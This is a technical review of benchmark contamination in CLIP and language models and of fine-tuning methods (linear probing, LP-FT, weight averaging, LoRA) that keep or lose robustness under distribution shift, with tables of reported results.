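A company that needs to sort drawings has little reason to care whether CLIP generalises to them or has already seen millions, because either way it works better than a network trained on photographs. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to their own work on language models in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. Developers could try to include every common task in the training data, and the models might then be very useful even if they generalised only shallowly. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this, but reply that developers should then say so openly, and that filling gaps between familiar examples may not be the same as handling new kinds of input.

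The distinction matters when the future inputs are not on the web. For example, a hospital may buy a scanner that did not exist when the pretraining data were collected. CLIP's accuracy on drawings is almost no help in predicting its accuracy on that scanner's images, because its pretraining data already included drawings.

This also affects how to interpret Cohen-Wang and colleagues' rule that pretraining helps models extrapolate. The models extrapolate beyond the task data, but they may not need to go beyond the pretraining data.

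### Hidden overlap in language models

Language models have the same problem, and the developers of most leading ones keep their training data secret. Spiesberger and colleagues studied Olmo 3, whose data are public. They looked for semantic duplicates, which are training items from which a model can learn everything it needs to solve a test item, even if the wording is completely different. For example, two programming exercises may both require a function that flattens a nested list.

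A search of all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data found at least one semantic duplicate for every test problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. Developers usually remove contamination by searching for shared strings of text, but no standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

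The researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy rose from 66.0% to 86–88%. Fine-tuning on texts that were similar but not duplicates gave 65–69%. The gain from the rewritten problems resembles domain contamination, because the model improved on problems whose duplicates it had not been trained on.

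It is less clear whether the improvement is specific to the benchmark. Accuracy on a related set of detective puzzles stayed at about 28%, but guessing gives 24%, so those puzzles may have been too hard to show any gain. In programming, however, training on duplicates of one benchmark, MBPP, also raised accuracy on another, HumanEval, from 55% to 67%.

Another experiment used a more realistic rate of duplication, with four duplicates of each problem per 10,000 training examples. Three models trained on this data scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half of MuSR than the same models trained on clean data. Even this rate may be high for MuSR, because it was estimated from MBPP, the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR, and the duplicates of all 125 problems together made up 5% of the training data.

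### What to check when the pretraining data are secret

Membership inference tests estimate whether a model was trained on a particular text. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) presents a test that uses short word sequences and needs only ordinary access to a model. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) uses the model's written continuations to estimate how probable a text is. On commercial models, this method identified an average of 42% of training texts while wrongly flagging 5% of other texts.

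If 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions were in the training data, a test with those rates would flag 42 of them and 45 of the other 900, so about half of its flags would be wrong. *Gap-K%* (2026) explains that the signal is weak because a model sees each pretraining text only a few times in a huge collection. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) adds that repetition across the collection can weaken the trace left by any single example.

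Published success rates for membership inference can also be too high. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (2026) criticises an evaluation that took images the model was trained on from LAION and images it was not trained on from MS-COCO. A method could do well there by telling the two collections apart, as a domain classifier does, without detecting whether an image was in the training data.

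Even a perfect membership test would detect only sample contamination. The same is true of test data collected after a model's training ended. A sketch drawn yesterday can't have been in the pretraining data, but millions of similar sketches can. Several other checks address domain contamination, each with its own weakness:

- **Use a control benchmark.** Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a second benchmark from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance. If a model improves on the main benchmark but not on the control, its improvement may be narrow.
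- **Sort the test images by how well the model already knows them.** *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) compares a pretrained model's features for each image with its features for the correct class name. Poorly matched images count as "out-of-pretraining". This needs the model but not its data. However, a poor match may mean that an image is difficult and not that its kind was absent, which is the same problem as with LAION-C.
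- **Make the model forget a domain.** Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, trained CLIP to give DomainNet images features indistinguishable from those of random noise, while continuing its normal training on other images. Accuracy on sketches was 45.5%, compared with 57.2% after the normal training alone. But accuracy on DomainNet's photographs also fell, from 80.7% to 73.3%, so some of the loss was general damage. The method also requires access to the model's weights.
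- **Train a substitute on public data.** A researcher can train a similar model with and without the domain in question, as the 2024 CLIP study did. This is expensive and can't reveal what the secret data contain, but it gives the most direct estimate of how much their contents could matter.

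## How fine-tuning keeps or loses robustness

A model such as CLIP can be good at recognising drawings before fine-tuning and much worse afterwards, so its OOD accuracy depends on how someone adapts it as well as on its pretraining data. Besides zero-shot use, linear probing and full fine-tuning, there are three common compromises:

- Linear probing then fine-tuning (LP-FT) trains the output layer first, then continues with all the weights.
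- Low-rank adapters keep the pretrained weights fixed and learn a small correction to some of them.
- Weight averaging fine-tunes the whole model, then averages its weights from before and after.

Zero-shot use can't damage the pretrained features, but the model must already be able to do the task. Jeon and colleagues found that CLIP named the right animal in only about 14% of iWildCam photographs. On simple coloured shapes, the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5, an image-and-text model, ranged from 49% to 86% depending on the prompt. Jeon and colleagues reported the best result among the prompts they tried, so even zero-shot scores can involve tuning on the test set.

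### Feature distortion

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain how full fine-tuning can do worse than linear probing on unfamiliar inputs:

1. Someone attaches a new output layer, with random weights, to a pretrained encoder.
2. The first predictions are poor, so training makes large changes to both the output layer and the encoder.
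3. The encoder's features change in the directions that the training inputs cover. In other directions they stay as they were.
4. The output layer settles on weights that suit the changed features.
5. An unfamiliar input still produces features close to the old ones, which no longer fit the output layer.

The mathematics is simplest for a linear encoder B and output weights v, which predict v·Bx for an input x. With squared loss, the gradient for B on one example is

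2(v·Bx − y) v xᵀ.

If a direction u is perpendicular to every training input x, then xᵀu = 0, so training never changes Bu. The theorem by Cohen-Wang and colleagues relies on the same fact. In their one-layer model, the unchanged weights keep their pretrained values. With two layers, the output layer can change so that it no longer works with the preserved weights.

Suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₂, and the pretrained encoder computes exactly this as its single feature, with weights (1, 1). The only training input is (1, 0), with output 1. If training takes very small steps, the results are:

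| Method | Starting output weight | Final encoder weights | Final output weight | Prediction for (1, 0) | Prediction for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | any | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0 | (1.27, 1) | 0.79 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Full fine-tuning | 2 | (0.55, 1) | 1.82 | 1 | 1.82 |
| LP-FT | 1, from the linear probe | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four models fit the training data perfectly, but the two fine-tuned from an arbitrary output weight get (0, 1) wrong. LP-FT avoids this error because its output layer already suits the features when fine-tuning begins, so the features change little.

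Kumar and colleagues proved that in linear networks like this, if the pretrained features are good enough and the OOD data include directions missing from the training data, the OOD error of fine-tuning stays above a fixed positive level throughout training, so stopping early can't eliminate it. Their proof for LP-FT covers only perfect pretrained features, for which linear probing alone would be enough.

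### Linear probing first

They tested the three methods on ten shifts, using ResNet-50s and a CLIP vision transformer. The table gives the average accuracy on the six in-distribution test sets and on the ten OOD test sets, then the accuracy on four of the OOD sets.

| Method | In-distribution | OOD | CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10 to STL | Sketches to other styles | Satellite images, new continents |
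|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% | 92.3% | 82.4% | 55.5% | 32.0% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% | 82.7% | 85.1% | 79.7% | 36.6% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% | 93.5% | 90.7% | 80.7% | 36.8% |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten out-of-distribution (OOD) test sets. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, which closely imitate the original test sets. Without the DomainNet sketches, linear probing's average OOD advantage falls from 6.9 points to about 5. Linear probing was also more accurate in-distribution on the sketches, perhaps because there were only about 20,000 training images, so there was no trade-off between the two kinds of accuracy in that case.

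Other measurements partly support the proposed mechanism. Even when Kumar and colleagues used OOD test accuracy to choose the stopping point and learning rate, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% accuracy OOD, compared with 67.1% for linear probing. On a set of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD images 0.0167. The OOD features moved less, as predicted, but they still moved almost as far as the in-distribution features, unlike in the linear example. LP-FT moved both at most about a seventeenth as far as fine-tuning did.

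Linear probing also needs good features. With an encoder from an older pretraining method, full fine-tuning beat linear probing on the same animal photographs, both in-distribution (96% to 92%) and out-of-distribution (71% to 66%).

A later evaluation found the opposite ranking on DomainNet, so linear probing does not always have the advantage. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) used seven methods to adapt a vision transformer pretrained on 14 million labelled images. They trained it on one style of picture and tested it on the others. Full fine-tuning had the highest OOD accuracy, about 73%, and linear probing the lowest, about 61%. OOD accuracy closely followed in-distribution accuracy. The two studies used different networks, pretraining and versions of DomainNet, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear. The transformer's frozen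 features may not have been good enough for drawings.

The two-step method has lasted better. *FACT* (2026), a three-phase method for fine-tuning with very few labels, still begins with a linear probe.

### Averaging the weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed a method called WiSE-FT. It fine-tunes a model and then computes

w = (1 − a) w_before + a w_after

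for every weight, where a is between 0 and 1. If a weight was 0.2 before fine-tuning and 0.6 after, a = 0.5 gives 0.4. The result is one model of the original size, so it costs no more to run.

These are the accuracies for a large CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet:

| Model | ImageNet | Average of the five shifts | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet Sketch | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
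| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 73.4% | 77.7% | 89.0% | 60.9% | 70.5% | 69.1% |
| Linear probe | 85.2% | 72.6% | 76.1% | 85.3% | 58.7% | 75.8% | 67.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2% | 68.6% | 65.4% | 79.8% | 57.9% | 76.8% | 63.3% |
| Averaged, a = 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% | 79.9% | 89.4% | 64.7% | 79.5% | 71.1% |

Full fine-tuning raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.6 points but lowered average accuracy under shift by 4.8 points. The averaged model beat both the zero-shot model and the fine-tuned one on all six test sets. Its mean accuracy is 9.9 points lower under shift than on ImageNet, compared with 3.2 points for the zero-shot model. The zero-shot model therefore has the smaller gap, even though it is less accurate on every test set.

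Averaging the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned models works, which is surprising because averaging two networks trained from different random starting weights usually gives a network no better than guessing. Here the fine-tuned model started from the pretrained one, and accuracy stays high all along the straight line between their weights.

Averaging the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models helps for a reason that is easiest to see when fine-tuning has changed only the output layer. In that case, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' class scores. Wortsman and colleagues found that the zero-shot model tended to be more confident than the fine-tuned model on shifted images, and less confident on ordinary ImageNet images. The more confident model has more influence on the average, and it is usually the better one for that kind of image.

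With a = 0.5, averaging also scored higher than full fine-tuning, by 3.5 points on satellite images, 6.2 on the wildlife images of iWildCam, and between 1.7 and 23.2 on four other shifts. In-distribution performance fell by at most 0.3 points. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy was below 30% on the satellite and wildlife images, so averaging can help even when the original model does poorly on the task.

The method normally requires a model that can classify without training. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) avoids this requirement for other pretrained models by training a linear probe, continuing with LP-FT, and averaging the two results.

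*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies weight averaging to language models fine-tuned on reasoning problems. The averaged models were more likely to solve a competition problem in at least one of several attempts. This gain reflects more varied answers and doesn't show that averaging protects language models against distribution shift.

### Robustness during fine-tuning

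In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) measured effective robustness after every pass through the training data. They fine-tuned models on CIFAR-10 after pretraining on ImageNet, and on ImageNet after pretraining on a Google dataset of 300 million images. Effective robustness rose until the middle of fine-tuning, then declined. By the end it had vanished on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, but some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Networks trained from scratch had no significant effective robustness at any point.

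A model can lose effective robustness while its OOD accuracy rises. On the baseline for ImageNet-V2, a model with 60% accuracy on ImageNet should get about 47% on ImageNet-V2, and one with 80% should get about 69%. A model that goes from 60% on ImageNet and 51% on ImageNet-V2 to 80% and 69% loses all four points of its effective robustness, but its OOD accuracy rises by 18 points. Both accuracies also rose in the experiments, so stopping when effective robustness peaked would have given a less accurate model. The losses that Wortsman and colleagues found are more serious, because full fine-tuning lowered CLIP's accuracy on drawings.

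Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to keep the effective robustness, but none worked. In one experiment, they mixed in ImageNet images while fine-tuning an ImageNet model on CIFAR-10. The model's ImageNet accuracy then fell from 69% to only 63%, rather than to 39%, but its effective robustness was no higher than without those images.

The decline doesn't occur on every dataset. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) followed ImageNet-pretrained networks through 12 passes of fine-tuning on iWildCam. The networks showed no particular trend over time and stayed close to the usual line for pretrained models, which lies above the line for models trained from scratch.

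### Low-rank adapters

A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, replaces a weight matrix W with W + UV, where W stays fixed and U and V are much smaller matrices. If W is 768 by 768 and U and V have rank 8, training adjusts 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. This restriction limits how far the features can move. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) found that full fine-tuning changed the features of deep layers considerably more than LoRA did. The paper treats this as a strength of full fine-tuning because the features can adapt more closely to the task.

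Xia (2026), in *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP*, compared full fine-tuning with LoRA in 80 runs, using the same four learning rates for both. Xia fine-tuned CLIP to classify either satellite images or pet breeds, then tested each model zero-shot on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. The original CLIP scored 60.2% on CIFAR-100. Models fine-tuned on satellite images averaged 11.3% with full fine-tuning and 45.1% with LoRA. For pets, the averages were 8.5% and 58.0%.

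The averages for pets overstate how well LoRA does, because at the lowest learning rate it had barely learned the task, with 19.1% accuracy. Comparing the best settings is fairer. At the highest learning rate, LoRA reached 91.9% on pets and kept 51.9% on CIFAR-100, while full fine-tuning never exceeded 91.2% on pets. So LoRA can preserve much more of the original model without losing task accuracy.

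But CIFAR-100 is a different task, not a shifted version of the same one, and Andreassen and colleagues showed that a model can keep its old abilities without gaining effective robustness on the new task. Xia's results are therefore only indirect evidence about distribution shift.

*LARGO* (2025) gives a direct test on questions about images. It adapted PaliGemma, an image-and-text model from Google, to one collection of questions and tested it on five others:

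| Method | In-distribution | Average of five OOD sets |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 43.7% | 24.5% |
| LoRA | 64.9% | 40.8% |
| LP-FT | 64.2% | 40.4% |
| Weight averaging | 64.3% | 40.2% |

Linear probing did far worse than the other methods, presumably because answering questions requires more than a new output layer. Neither LP-FT nor weight averaging improved on plain LoRA, but the three scored within a point of one another. The model also already used a LoRA adapter, which may have left less distortion to repair. The paper proposes a competing method, so there was little incentive to tune these methods carefully.

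### How much pretraining data, and how varied

Ramanujan and colleagues also varied the pretraining data and fine-tuned each network on iWildCam. The number of pretraining images had the largest effect on robustness. Pretraining on 5,000 ImageNet images gave about the same robustness as training from scratch, while 25,000 gave a clear improvement.

The content of the pretraining images had surprisingly little effect on robustness. Pretraining on ImageNet's objects gave the same effective robustness as pretraining on its animals, although the task was to identify animals. With the total number of images fixed, neither the number of classes nor the variety within each class (four kinds of thing or twelve) made a difference. Merging the 1,000 labels into 232 broader ones reduced robustness only slightly, and even pretraining with five labels was better than none.

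Computer-generated fractals, however, helped much less than photographs. At 150,000 images, realistic pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion worked as well as photographs, but at a million they did slightly worse.

More pretraining data also seems to stop helping eventually. CLIP models pretrained on up to 400 million images fell on the same line as networks pretrained on ImageNet's 1.3 million. Andreassen and colleagues found that peak effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1 grew with the amount of pretraining data and then levelled off, although they suspected that a fixed number of training steps caused the plateau. They also credit the diversity of the data, but their larger datasets were also more diverse, so the comparison can't separate the effects of size and diversity.

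These findings come mainly from one task. On satellite images, pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch follow the same line, so pretraining adds no effective robustness. The findings may also not apply to CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on drawings, which depends heavily on whether its pretraining data included drawings.

### Choosing a method without the OOD test set

In-distribution validation data alone can't determine which method will be most accurate under distribution shift, because the same networks can rank differently on different shifted test sets. When Kumar and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning was 5.5 points more accurate than linear probing in-distribution and 9.6 points more accurate on CIFAR-10.1, but 2.7 points less accurate on STL.

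Fine-tuning settings are hard to choose because models with similar accuracy on ImageNet can differ much more under distribution shift. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with two learning rates that differed tenfold. ImageNet accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points, but accuracy under shift differed by up to 8 points.

An OOD validation set made from other groups, like iWildCam's extra cameras, is the most direct solution. When the data have no groups to spare, the following procedure seems reasonable:

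1. **Fix a default in advance.** Use weight averaging with a = 0.5 if the model has a zero-shot classifier, and LP-FT if it doesn't. For the large CLIP model, picking a on the test sets would have gained only 0.3 points on ImageNet and 0.5 on average under shift.
2. **Use in-distribution validation to detect underfitting.** It would have exposed the LoRA model with 19% accuracy on pets. Among learning rates with nearly equal validation accuracy, the lowest is probably safest. In one series of CLIP experiments, raising the rate from very low to moderate added 5 points on ImageNet but cost 8 under shift.
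3. **Average several settings instead of picking one.** Roschkowski (2025), in *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters*, trained several small add-on networks with randomly chosen settings on top of a frozen encoder, using 2 to 16 labelled images per class. Their averaged output was more accurate and more robust than any one of them, and they can be merged into a single add-on.
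4. **Keep simple reference models.** Train a linear probe, and record the zero-shot score if there is one, with the prompt chosen beforehand. If the final model does worse than either on the OOD test, fine-tuning has probably damaged useful features.
5. **Run the OOD test once, after choosing everything else.** Anyone who goes back to change a or the learning rate after seeing the result needs a new test set.
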